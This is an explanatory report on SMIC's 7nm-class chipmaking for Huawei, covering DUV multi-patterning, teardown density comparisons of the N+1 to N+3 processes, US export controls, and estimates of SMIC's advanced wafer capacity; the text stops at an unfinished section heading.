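# SMIC's 7nm chips for Huawei: the physical evidence, the company's statements and the US response

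## SMIC, Huawei and the restrictions they work under

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is the largest contract chipmaker in mainland China. Since 2023 it has made processors for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, using processes that outside analysts put in the 7nm class. The United States has tried since 2020 to keep SMIC from making anything at 10nm or below, and SMIC has never received the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC, Samsung and Intel use for their most advanced chips. By 2026 SMIC was nevertheless shipping chips made with a third generation of the process.

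### The companies

SMIC is a contract chipmaker, or foundry. It makes chips on silicon wafers for the companies that design and sell them. Zhang Rujing founded it in Shanghai in 2000, and Chinese state funds are among its main shareholders. Taiwan's TSMC is the largest foundry. SMIC ranked third in the world in 2024 and had revenue of $9.33 billion in 2025. It built its business on older technology, and in the third quarter of 2021 processes of 28nm and below brought in only 18% of its wafer revenue. Volume production at 14nm began in November 2019. SMIC calls its next processes N+1, N+2 and N+3, and analysts count them as its first, second and third 7nm-class generations.

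HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, develops the Kirin processors for phones, the Kunpeng processors for servers and the Ascend accelerators for AI. It has no factories, so what it can sell depends on which foundries will manufacture its designs.

Two co-chief executives run SMIC. Zhao Haijun looks after operations and usually answers analysts' questions about capacity and demand. Liang Mong Song was a senior research director at TSMC and later worked for Samsung. SMIC hired him in 2017 to develop its advanced processes, from 14nm onwards.

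### What "7nm" means

"7nm" is a label, and since the late 1990s the number in a process name has not referred to any particular dimension on the chip. On TSMC's first 7nm process, which reached volume production in 2018, the transistor gates repeat every 57nm and the tightest metal wires every 40nm. In 2021 Intel renamed its "10nm Enhanced SuperFin" process "Intel 7" because it was roughly equivalent to what TSMC sold as 7nm.

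Engineers compare processes by pitch and density instead. Pitch is the distance from one repeated feature, such as a wire, a gate or a fin (the upright sliver of silicon that carries a transistor's current), to the next. Density is the number of transistors per square millimetre, and it depends on the small standard blocks, or cells, from which designers assemble logic. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a teardown for the research firm SemiAnalysis, use the common formula:

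density = 0.6 × (transistors per mm² in a NAND gate) + 0.4 × (transistors per mm² in a scan flip-flop)

The NAND gate is about the simplest logic cell, and the flip-flop is a larger one that stores a bit. On TSMC's N6, a later refinement of its 7nm process, the gate pitch is 57nm and the cells are 240nm high. A two-input NAND gate has four transistors and is three gate pitches wide, so it covers 3 × 57 × 240 = 41,040 square nanometres, or about 97 million transistors per square millimetre. Transistors are packed more tightly in flip-flops, and the weighted average of the two cells for N6 is 107.7 million. Two processes of equal density can still differ a good deal in speed, power use and cost.

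Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A 12-inch wafer has room for roughly 450 phone processors of 140 square millimetres, about the size of Huawei's Kirin 9030, after allowing for the incomplete ones at the edge. At an 80% yield the foundry gets 360 working chips, and at 40% it gets 180 for the same processing cost.

Capacity is the number of wafers a manufacturer can process in a month, and utilisation is the share of that capacity it uses. SMIC reports capacity in 8-inch equivalents. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so 45,000 wafers a month in SMIC's reporting could mean 20,000 wafers of the 12-inch size used for advanced chips.

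### Why lithography is the obstacle

To print one layer of a chip, a machine called a scanner shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Etching then cuts the pattern into the material underneath. Optics limit how close together the lines can be:

smallest pitch = 2 × k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor k covers everything else in the process; it cannot go below 0.25, and about 0.28 is realistic in a factory. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use 193nm light and have an aperture of 1.35, which gives a limit of 2 × 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or 80nm. The standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine uses 13.5nm light and has an aperture of 0.33, so the same formula gives about 23nm. Manufacturers have worked well above that limit. Samsung, for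 example, used single EUV exposures for wires 36nm apart in its 7nm process.

A 7nm-class chip needs some wires about 40nm apart, half the smallest spacing that one DUV exposure can print. DUV can still make such chips through multi-patterning. TSMC used this method, without any EUV, for its first 7nm process and brought in EUV only for later versions, so SMIC was using a method that others had already shown to work.

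The simplest form of multi-patterning divides the lines between two masks and prints the second set in the gaps left by the first. The other main form, spacer patterning, needs only one exposure for the lines. The manufacturer prints temporary lines 80nm apart, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on their sides. Removing the temporary lines leaves two walls of film in place of each line, with the walls 40nm apart. Repeating the process with these walls as the temporary lines reduces the spacing to 20nm.

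SMIC's N+3 process uses single exposure, double patterning and quadruple patterning. In the Kirin 9030, Ahmad and Wagner measured wires 80–82nm apart in the middle layers, which a single exposure can print. Wires in a lower layer are 40nm apart, at the limit of double patterning. The tightest wires are 32.5nm apart. Double patterning would have to start from lines 65nm apart, which DUV cannot print, but quadruple patterning starts from lines 130nm apart, which DUV can print easily.

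Splitting a layer between two masks doubles the exposures and makes the result depend on alignment. If lines and gaps are both 20nm wide, a second exposure that lands 4nm off turns two equal gaps into one of 16nm and one of 24nm. The industry's roadmap for 7nm allows an alignment error of 3.6nm. Spacer patterning avoids this error because the lines position themselves, but it needs at least one more mask to cut them to length, and the cuts must be aligned too. Any error in the width of the temporary lines also produces alternating wide and narrow gaps. A second round of spacer patterning adds more deposition and etching, usually more cut masks, and another source of width error. In N+3's tightest layer, Ahmad and Wagner found line widths alternating between about 21.5 and 24nm.

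Extra steps lower yield because the losses multiply. In a hypothetical case where each extra step spoiled half a percent of the chips, thirty extra steps would spoil 14% of them. Repeated exposures also take up machine time. A scanner that can process 6,000 wafers a day on a single-exposure layer finishes only 1,500 if the layer needs four exposures.

### The restrictions, 2019 to 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. These cover American goods wherever they are, foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled US content, and some foreign goods made with US technology. BIS tightened its restrictions on Huawei in 2020 mainly by expanding that last group.

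The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began with the Entity List, which names organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with items covered by its regulations. On 16 May 2019 it added Huawei and 68 affiliates outside the United States, including HiSilicon. The bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites a US indictment that accused Huawei of supplying Iran with American goods and services without the required licences. Applications to supply Huawei faced a "presumption of denial". The law firm Faegre Drinker's *SMIC, 60 More Entities Added to the Entity List* (2020) explains that this means BIS will probably refuse unless there is a strong case that the sale will not harm national security.

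The listing left a large gap because TSMC made Huawei's chips in Taiwan, and the regulations did not cover most of that production. According to EMSNow's *BIS Amends Direct Product Rule To Target Huawei*, the Commerce Department complained that Huawei kept ordering chips from overseas foundries that used American software and technology.

On 15 May 2020 BIS responded with a foreign direct product rule written for Huawei. Under the rule (Federal Register, 2020), a chip made abroad and bound for Huawei needs a US licence if it meets two conditions. First, the factory or a piece of equipment essential to making the chip must be a product of specified US technology or software. Second, the chip must come from a design or technology that Huawei or a listed affiliate developed. Testing machines count as essential equipment, and practically every advanced foundry uses some American tools, so almost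 all of them met the first condition. Chips already in production could ship until 14 September 2020.

Huawei could still buy ready-made chips designed by other companies until the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that route on 17 August 2020. Its rule, *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List*, drops the design condition and requires a licence whenever a covered foreign-made item will go into something Huawei makes or buys, or whenever Huawei is a party to the deal. The State Department said it wanted to stop Huawei getting round the law through "alternative chip production" and off-the-shelf chips, according to the law firm White & Case in *BIS Issues Rules on the Scope of Entity List Restrictions*.

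TSMC stopped producing chips for Huawei in late 2020. Huawei had been one of its largest customers and, according to Ahmad and Wagner, the only one using its first EUV process. Huawei turned to the American company Qualcomm for processors for its flagship phones, but export controls limited these to 4G versions.

The Huawei rule makes no exception for foundries in China. It covers transfers within a country as well as exports, so on its face a Chinese factory with American equipment also needs a US licence to deliver Huawei-designed chips to Huawei.

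SMIC was the obvious replacement for TSMC, but it had no EUV machines. In 2018 it had ordered one for $120 million from ASML, the Dutch firm that is their only maker. The US government pressed the Netherlands to stop the sale. The Dutch government did so through its own export licensing, separately from the US Entity List, and the machine never arrived.

SMIC's own listing took effect on 18 December 2020 and also covered ten related companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) bases the listing on China's policy of military-civil fusion, which joins civilian industry to military needs, and on evidence of dealings between SMIC and China's military industry. Suppliers now needed a licence for everything subject to the regulations. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and below, including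 EUV, and judge all other items case by case.

A Commerce official called this a "forward-looking technology redline", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020). The official said SMIC was mostly making older kinds of chip and "certainly would need a U.S. tool" to reach production at 10nm and below.

The rule does not specify which items the word "uniquely" covers, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard noted in *Commerce Adds Seventy-Seven Parties to Export Blacklist*. An EUV scanner plainly qualifies, but most of the etching, deposition and inspection tools in a 7nm line also serve 14nm and 28nm production, so a supplier could argue that they were not unique to 7nm. Multi-patterning relies on this general-purpose equipment, so the wording was weakest for the tools SMIC most needed.

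The rules of 7 October 2022 made licensing depend on the factory using a tool rather than on the tool itself. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence for any item subject to the regulations if the exporter knows that the item is for making chips at a Chinese factory that produces advanced ones. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the threshold for logic chips as 16nm or 14nm and below with non-planar transistors, which include the fin-shaped kind SMIC had been making since 2019. BIS presumes that it will deny licences for Chinese-owned factories and decides case by case for those owned by multinationals.

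At the same time, BIS created a new category of advanced chipmaking equipment that needs a licence for export to China. It also required "U.S. persons" to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production there, even where the equipment is foreign-made and not otherwise covered by the regulations.

These rules were far stricter than the 2020 listing, but they came late. SMIC kept the machines it had already installed, and SemiAnalysis had reported months earlier that N+1 chips were shipping. Purchases of DUV scanners from ASML still depended largely on the Dutch government. The US tightened the rules again from 2023.

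### What is in dispute

In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a processor made by SMIC. One of three disputes since then is whether the chips are really 7nm. Laboratories can settle much of this by measuring pitch and density under a microscope, but people can still disagree about how much density should matter relative to speed and power use.

How many chips SMIC can make is harder to establish. A phone teardown proves that the process works, but it doesn't reveal the yield or the number of wafers produced, which determine how many phones and AI accelerators Huawei can supply.

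The third argument, over whether the export controls failed, is partly about their purpose. They failed to hold SMIC to the limit set in 2020, since it now makes chips more advanced than that limit allowed. If the aim was to keep Chinese chipmaking behind, expensive and small in volume, judging the controls requires yields and wafer counts that SMIC does not publish.

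## Whether the chips are really 7nm

SMIC itself described N+1 as slightly short of 7nm. On the earnings call of 14 February 2020, an analyst asked whether the process was in the range of TSMC's and Samsung's 7nm or nearer to 8 or 10nm. Liang Mong Song replied that, compared with SMIC's 14nm process, N+1 ran 20% faster, used 57% less power, and shrank logic circuits by 63% and a whole chip by 55%. He said this was very close to 7nm in power and area. The speed gain, however, was smaller than the usual 7nm gain of about 35%.

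Logic that needs 37% of its former area is 2.7 times as dense. N+1's 20% speed gain compares with 35% for the 7nm benchmark, so N+1 would run about 11% slower (1.20 ÷ 1.35 = 0.89), assuming that both gains start from equally fast 14nm processes.

Published versions of the call differ on how much smaller logic area is in N+1 than in 14nm. In SMIC's *Earnings Call Transcript*, it falls "to" 63%, which would make N+1 only 1.6 times as dense. In CDRinfo's *China's SMIC Says Its N-1 Production Process Could Partially Compete With 7nm* (2020), it falls by 63%, which would make N+1 2.7 times as dense. Later evidence supports the larger reduction. In *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* (2022), the semiconductor analyst Scotten Jones put N+1 at 89 million transistors per square millimetre. Dividing by 2.7 gives 33 million for SMIC's 14nm process, which is typical of that generation,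 while dividing by 1.6 gives 56 million, which is too dense for 14nm.

Liang also said SMIC had designed N+1 for low-cost products, with about ten fewer masks than a normal 7nm process. N+2 would have similar power and density but better performance. SMIC planned both processes without EUV, although it meant to move a few N+2 layers to EUV once it had the machines.

### The Bitcoin miner

TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart and sells the measurements, reported the first N+1 chip in July 2022. The chip came from a Bitcoin-mining machine sold by MinerVa. SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* reports that MinerVa said production had begun in July 2021. The chip measures just 19.3 square millimetres, and each machine holds 360 of them. SemiAnalysis called the process N+2 at the time, but TechInsights identifies it as N+1.

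A miner is about the easiest first product for a new process. It repeats one calculation, so most of the chip consists of copies of the same logic circuit, and TechInsights considered it less sensitive than other chips to variations in manufacturing. Its small size also helps. Suppose a process leaves one fatal defect per 200 square millimetres on average, scattered at random. About 91% of chips the size of the miner would have no fatal defects, compared with 59% of chips the size of the 107-square-millimetre phone processor SMIC made two years later.

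Miners also need very little memory. Most processors keep the data they are working on in SRAM, a fast on-chip memory built from millions of identical cells. TechInsights used the term "true 7nm" only for a process in which both the logic and the memory cells had shrunk, and the miner provided evidence only about the logic. In *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*, the firm therefore wrote that the chip "may be leading to a true 7nm process".

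After comparing N+1 with other manufacturers' processes, TechInsights concluded more definitely that it belonged in the 7nm group with those of Intel, TSMC and Samsung. The firm based this on the height and width of N+1's standard cells, even though N+1's fins, gates and wires were further apart than those of the other three. The journalist Peter Clarke objected that the freely available documents left out the pitch of the first metal layer, one of the main parameters of any process (Clarke, in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights*).

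A teardown shows a chip's structures, materials and dimensions but cannot identify the machines that made it, as Abt explained on TechInsights' behalf in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*. The main evidence that SMIC worked without EUV is that it never received an EUV machine. Analysts can sometimes infer the patterning method from the spacing and width of the lines, as Ahmad and Wagner did for N+3. But when they examined a TSMC chip for comparison, they declined to say from their cross-sections which layers had used EUV.

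The same limit applies to a TechInsights headline, *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*. The text under it is much weaker. It refers only to restrictions on the most advanced equipment, and SMIC had plenty of older Western machines.

### Wide pitches and short cells

Jones, who had seen TechInsights' measurements, set out the case for and against calling N+1 a 7nm process. The case against is that its fins are further apart than those of TSMC's 10nm process, while its gate pitch and second-layer metal pitch are the same. By these dimensions, N+1 is a slightly loose 10nm process. Clarke had likewise written in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* that people in the industry generally considered it closer to 10nm.

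The case for calling the chips 7nm rests on the height of their cells. Engineers measure this height in tracks, the number of parallel wires that fit across a cell. TSMC's 10nm cells are 8.25 tracks high and Samsung's are 8.75, while those of SMIC's N+1 process are only 6. If the wires are equally far apart, an N+1 cell is 27% shorter than TSMC's, so about 1.4 times as many fit in the same space.

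N+1 also saves width. Neighbouring cells need isolation between them, which takes up one gate pitch in N+1 and two in older processes. With one pitch of isolation, a NAND gate is three gate pitches wide, so a second would increase its area by a third.

Together these savings produce the density of 89 million transistors per square millimetre, which Jones considered very similar to that of Samsung's and TSMC's first 7nm generations. He concluded that N+1 is a 7nm "class" process. That seems right, since "7nm" doesn't refer to any single dimension and the benefit a chip designer gets from a smaller process is density.

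The gate pitch has to fit the gate, the electrical contact beside it and the insulating spacers between them. Manufacturers often widen it to improve performance, and Jones suspected that SMIC had done so because it was struggling to make small contacts and gates that performed well enough. His suspicion fits Liang's admission, two years before anyone outside SMIC examined the chip, that N+1 matched 7nm in area but was slower.

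### Did SMIC copy TSMC?

TechInsights wrote in its first brief on the miner that early images suggested "a close copy of TSMC 7nm process technology". Taiwan's *United Daily News* used TechInsights' images to argue that SMIC's and TSMC's 7nm chips were virtually the same, according to Wccftech's *China's Largest Chipmaker Copied TSMC's Chip Designs Say Reports*. The accusation was easy to believe because Liang had worked for TSMC, and because TSMC had already sued SMIC twice for copying its technology, according to PhoneArena's *China's largest foundry raises alarm with production of basic 7nm SoCs*.

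Jones's measurements show that N+1 does not exactly copy the dimensions of TSMC's first 7nm process. All of N+1's key pitches are wider, and its narrow isolation between cells is more advanced, because TSMC introduced that feature only with its second 7nm generation. But both companies used 6-track cells and did without EUV, and TechInsights' later comparison found "many similarities".

Some resemblance would have arisen anyway, because two manufacturers with the same kind of scanner face the same optical limits and tend to reach similar solutions. But much of what one chipmaker could take from another leaves little trace in the finished chip, including the order of the steps, the chemistry, the machine settings and the list of approaches that failed. Jones allowed that SMIC may have adopted elements of TSMC's process, and the physical evidence does little to settle whether it did.

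heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* repeats the charge for N+2, but Ahmad and Wagner's measurements point to further differences. N+2 and N+3 have three lines in the first full metal layer for every two gates, while TSMC's N6 has one line per gate. TSMC has used the three-to-two ratio itself, on its first EUV process and on its 5nm family, so SMIC's choice was hardly original. It was different from the process that SMIC stood accused of copying.

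### The Mate 60 Pro

The Kirin 9000S, the processor in Huawei's 2023 Mate 60 Pro, was a much harder test of SMIC's process. It measures 107 square millimetres, while the Kirin 9000 that TSMC had made for Huawei on its 5nm process measured 105. TechInsights first found that the new chip was more advanced than SMIC's 14nm chips but had larger features than 5nm chips. It then measured the gate pitch, fin pitch and lower metal layer pitches, and concluded that SMIC had made the chip on its N+2 process.

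Huawei put less on the new chip than on the Kirin 9000, so their nearly equal sizes do not mean nearly equal density. For example, the Kirin 9000's AI section had two larger cores and a small one, while Huawei's N+2 processors had one of each, probably to save area, according to Ahmad and Wagner.

A phone processor cannot work without a large amount of SRAM, so the Kirin 9000S settled whether SMIC's process could produce it, a question the miner had left open. In *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro*, TechInsights called the Kirin the first commercial chip it had seen from a Chinese foundry that combined such an advanced process with embedded memory cells. The usual SRAM cell has six very small transistors that must match closely, and a process that varies too much from place to place will produce cells that lose their data. On the Kirin 9020, a later N+2 processor, one 8-megabyte shared cache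 alone needs about 67 million cells.

Ahmad and Wagner describe N+2's memory cells as unusually large, bigger than those of comparable 7nm-class processes, so SMIC did not quite reach the 7nm standard in this respect. The phone showed that N+2 could make a complete modern processor, but its memory took up more room than it would have if TSMC had made the chip.

Ahmad and Wagner's cell dimensions also allow an estimate of N+2's logic density. Its cells are 252nm high, and its gate pitch works out at 63nm. On N+3 the figures are 228nm and 57nm, with a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre. Scaling by area gives:

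113.4 × (57 × 228) ÷ (63 × 252) ≈ 93 million transistors per square millimetre

This inference assumes that the two processes lay out their cells similarly. The same scaling gives 107.7 million for TSMC's N6, exactly the figure that Ahmad and Wagner report. The 93 million figure also fits Liang's 2020 statement that N+2 would differ from N+1 in performance, since it is only 4% higher than Jones's figure for N+1.

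| Process | Example chip | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density (million transistors per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+1 | MinerVa miner | same as TSMC's 10nm | 6 tracks | 89 |
| SMIC N+2 | Kirin 9000S | 63nm | 252nm | about 93 (inferred) |
| SMIC N+3 | Kirin 9030 | 57nm | 228nm | 113.4 |
| TSMC N6 | MediaTek Helio G99 | 57nm | 240nm | 107.7 |

Jones suggested in 2022 that SMIC could tighten its pitches to match TSMC's first 7nm process, perhaps by 2023, and so reach a second-generation 7nm or even a 6nm process. N+2 arrived in 2023, but its gates were still 63nm apart. SMIC didn't match TSMC's 57nm gate pitch until N+3, in late 2025.

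### N+3 and the comparison with 5nm

Before anyone had opened the Kirin 9030, observers guessed its process might be 5nm, 6nm or an improved N+2. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), published on 11 December, identified it as N+3, a scaled-down version of the earlier 7nm-class process that remained well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm. A week later, however, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) referred to performance "approaching 5nm-class technology".

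Ahmad and Wagner's teardown supports the earlier, more cautious assessment. N+3 is about 5% denser than N6, a process that does use EUV. They estimate that a further SMIC generation would match TSMC's 5nm at 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre. N+3's density is about 18% below that.

The process is still a real improvement over N+2. The gate pitch and the cell height each fell by 9.5%, which should shrink logic by 18%. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node* inferred instead, from TechInsights' wording, that the gate and fin pitches had hardly changed and that the gains came from wiring and layout. The Kirin 9030's mid-sized processor core, almost unchanged in design from the Kirin 9020's, shrank by about 22%, and Ahmad and Wagner attribute most of that to the process. Memory shrank by about 19%, partly because N+2's memory cells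 had been oversized.

SMIC also moved the gate's electrical contact directly above the working part of the transistor, which allows a shorter cell. In N6, the contact is to one side.

The tightest wires on N+3, made with quadruple patterning, have a pitch of 32.5nm, compared with a minimum of 36nm on 18A, the process Intel uses for its newest processors. But these wires only make short connections inside a cell. The wires that link one cell to another have a 40nm pitch, the same as on N6, and the pitch in the next layer up is about 10% larger than N6's. Intel can also use looser wiring because it delivers power from the back of the chip. A single pitch is therefore a poor guide to the whole process, as it was when N+1's wide gate pitch made that process look like 10nm.

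The Kirin 9030 does worst on power efficiency. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, making it more than five times as efficient. Even the main core of Apple's M1, a 5nm chip from 2020, is 57% faster than Huawei's fastest core at similar power.

These comparisons reflect both the manufacturing process and the chip design. Apple's current chips use TSMC processes several generations beyond N6, and Ahmad and Wagner also blame Huawei's core designs, which are a few generations old. A fair test of the processes would compare the same core made on N+3 and N6, but nobody has published one.

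SMIC's process, or at least the set of cells available on it, probably limits the chip's speed. TSMC offers N6 customers a compact cell with two fins per transistor and a faster one with three. Ahmad and Wagner found only two-fin cells in the Kirin 9030, even in its fastest core, where a designer would normally accept a larger cell to gain speed. In tests, two of the chip's three kinds of core also failed to hold their rated top frequencies, though heat, power or stability could each explain that.

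Huawei's newest processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, makes the density figures harder to interpret because it consists of two chips bonded one on top of the other. It is used in the Mate 90 Pro Max, which Huawei launched on 1 October 2026. Bùi assigns the computing layer to N+3 and the layer with most of the cache to N+2 in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. Huawei puts the density at 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million in the Kirin 9030 Pro, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026).

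Both numbers come from Huawei's method of counting, which gives 155 million for a process that Ahmad and Wagner put at 113.4 million. The larger number also counts two layers of transistors stacked over the same area. Each layer has 119 million, less than Huawei's figure for the older, unstacked chip. Li (2026) reported in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* that Huawei says the process node has not changed.

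## What SMIC's executives say about equipment and capacity

Teardowns cannot show how many chips SMIC makes, but the company publishes its total capacity and output every quarter. Its executives then take analysts' questions on a call. They have talked readily on these calls about export licences, late equipment deliveries and spending, but much less about 7nm.

### Licences and late machines, 2021 to 2025

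In February 2021, seven weeks after the US added SMIC to the Entity List, the company's chief financial officer, Gao Yonggang, forecast that revenue would grow by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage that year, down from 25% in 2020. In making the forecast, he assumed that the listing would not seriously disrupt operations. SMIC (2021) warned investors that suppliers' licence applications would take time and might not succeed.

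Zhao and Liang planned to spend $4.3 billion that year, most of it on processes older than 14nm. They wanted to add monthly capacity for 10,000 12-inch wafers and at least 45,000 8-inch wafers on those older processes. For newer processes, they said only that they would "consider strengthening" SMIC's first two generations of fin-shaped transistors, 14nm and N+1. Five months later, SMIC began producing MinerVa's mining chip on N+1, a 7nm-class process.

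The outlook was worse in November 2022, a month after BIS tied licences to the factory using the equipment. SMIC (2022) told investors that, on a preliminary reading, the new rules had "an adverse impact on our production and operation". Zhao repeated this on the call and said it was too soon to forecast the precise effect, as Horwitz (2022) reported in *Chinese chipmaker SMIC warns of impact from U.S. export controls*. SMIC expected revenue to fall by 13% to 15% in the following quarter. It blamed both weak demand for phones and consumer electronics and customers' need for time to interpret the rules, so the forecast doesn't isolate the effect of the controls.

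Zhao also said that SMIC's technology and expansion plans did not violate US rules, according to Bloomberg's *China Top Chipmaker Misses Earnings Estimates as Sanctions Bite* (2022). Lin reported in *SMIC increases capex to secure equipment, talent not affected by US restrictions* that five subsidiaries were to add capacity for 340,000 12-inch wafers a month over five to seven years. Zhao's claim was plausible for the expansion plans because the products listed for these subsidiaries included specialty memory, image sensors, display drivers and power-management chips, and most of these do not need a 7nm process.

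At the same time, SMIC raised its planned spending for 2022 from $5.0 billion to $6.6 billion, mainly because it had to pay in advance for machines with long delivery times. These deposits raise a year's spending without bringing in any machines sooner, so the increase is weak evidence of how fast capacity was growing.

In February 2023, SMIC said that volume production at its new Beijing plant would start one or two quarters late because critical machines had been delayed. The plant was for 28nm and older processes, so the delays affected more than SMIC's most advanced lines. In November, about ten weeks after the Mate 60 Pro went on sale, SMIC raised its planned spending for the year to about $7.5 billion. It spent $7.3 billion in 2024.

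In May 2025 Zhao said that a mishap during annual factory maintenance had reduced the accuracy and yield of some processes, and that some newly installed equipment had needed improvement before it performed properly.

### Nearly full in 2026

SMIC's revenue rose from $2.51 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $3.01 billion in the second, according to its *中芯国际截至2026年6月30日止三个月未经审核业绩公布* (2026). The company ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter and told customers to expect "fairer pricing", according to James's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026). In August, Zhao forecast third-quarter utilisation of about 95%, even after counting newly added capacity (Eastmoney, *中芯国际赵海军：三季度计入新增产能后的产能利用率预计维持在95%左右高位*, 2026).

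Utilisation reached 97.3%. Capacity grew over the same quarter from 1.097 million to 1.117 million 8-inch equivalent wafers a month, according to 张 (2026), in *AI拉动中芯、华虹业绩，四季度量价齐升趋势有望延续*. Utilisation rose partly because SMIC ran fewer engineering wafers to make room for urgent orders. Zhao expected it to slip slightly in the fourth quarter as SMIC resumed more of its engineering and research work.

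Zhao said in November that equipment was in short supply worldwide, delivery times had lengthened and some delivery dates were uncertain. According to IT之家's *中芯国际赵海军：智能手机和消费电子需求仍较为疲弱，本土化切换带动三领域增长* (2026), he said this would not affect the year's expansion plans but might disrupt spending. Quarterly spending had just dropped from $1.84 billion to $1.09 billion. Long waits had raised spending in 2022 because of deposits, but they could hold it down in 2026, presumably because some payments fall due only when machines arrive.

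Zhao said the industry consensus was for a severe shortage in 2027 that would last until the middle or second half of 2028. Supply of AI-related memory might then roughly match demand, but AI processors and the chips that support them could stay scarce.

Zhao attributed the record third quarter to unexpectedly fast growth in demand for these supporting chips. Caixin's *中芯国际二季度净利润同比增217.5% 人工智能配套芯片收入环比增4成* (2026) had reported that SMIC's revenue from them grew about 40% in the second quarter. They include specialty memory, controllers and power chips made with a technology called BCD, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) in China's state-run *Global Times*. An AI server needs many such chips around its processors, and SMIC can make them on older lines, so growth in this revenue is poor evidence that SMIC is making more Ascend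 processors.

### What SMIC does not disclose

SMIC's executives do not appear to have confirmed publicly that the company makes 7nm chips for Huawei. An industry expert told Lin in 2022 that SMIC "has not admitted" mass-producing 7nm chips, although Liang's team had developed and produced them. Xie Zhifeng, an SMIC co-founder, came closer in 2026, saying that China's domestic logic chips now performed at the level of 7nm and 5nm chips and describing SMIC's path from 14nm through N+1, N+2 and N+3 (ChinaTechNews, *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance as Chinese Tech Sector Adapts*, 2026). But Xie's claim was about performance, and a co-founder does not speak for the present management.

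SMIC's accounts also give little information about its 7nm production. For the third quarter of 2021, SMIC still published its revenue by process, but it combined 28nm with everything newer. Its report for the third quarter of 2022 broke down revenue only by region, service, application and wafer size. Smartphone chips brought in 14.3% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or at most about $460 million, but that includes every kind of phone chip SMIC makes.

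Company-wide capacity is just as unhelpful, because Huawei's phones need so few wafers. A 12-inch wafer has room for roughly 600 processors the size of the 107-square-millimetre Kirin 9000S. Ten million phones a year need 833,000 working processors a month. The yields here are illustrative:

- At a 50% yield, each wafer gives 300 working chips, and SMIC needs about 2,800 wafers a month.
- At a 20% yield, each wafer gives 120, and SMIC needs about 7,000.

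SMIC's total monthly capacity of 1.117 million 8-inch equivalents equals about 496,000 12-inch wafers. The phones would take 0.6% of that in the first case and 1.4% in the second. In the third quarter of 2026, SMIC added the equivalent of 9,000 12-inch wafers a month, more than either case requires. Production for Huawei could double or halve without noticeably changing the company's totals.

### Outside estimates of 7nm-class capacity

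Analysts therefore work from equipment purchases, industry sources and the supply of other components, and their estimates differ widely. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), another SemiAnalysis report, puts SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. It forecasts 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls these figures conservative.

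People in the industry gave a similar number to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, saying SMIC was aiming for 50,000 7nm wafers a month by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. They also said two Chinese firms, SiEn and Pensun, had obtained etching, deposition and inspection tools of the kind SMIC needed by telling American suppliers they would use them only for chips less advanced than 14nm.

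The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported a much lower figure in February 2026. Its sources said that China as a whole was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers of relatively advanced chips, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Some of the gap may come from comparing output with capacity, since a factory can have machines in place for 45,000 wafers and process far fewer while engineers are still getting the new tools to work. But a factory running at less than half its capacity would fit badly with the many reports that customers cannot get enough 7nm wafers.

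| Source | What the figure covers | 12-inch wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, quoted by Wccftech | SMIC's 7nm target for end of 2025 | 50,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below, end of 2025 | 45,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | The same, 2026 | 60,000 |
| Nikkei, quoted by TrendForce | China's advanced output, early 2026 | under 20,000 |

The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that SMIC planned to double its 7nm capacity the following year (The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production* describes the effect on SMIC's shares). Doubling would give fewer than 40,000 wafers a month using the Nikkei figure, or 90,000 using the SemiAnalysis figure, which is 50% more than SemiAnalysis expected for 2026.

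### Why a yield figure needs a chip size

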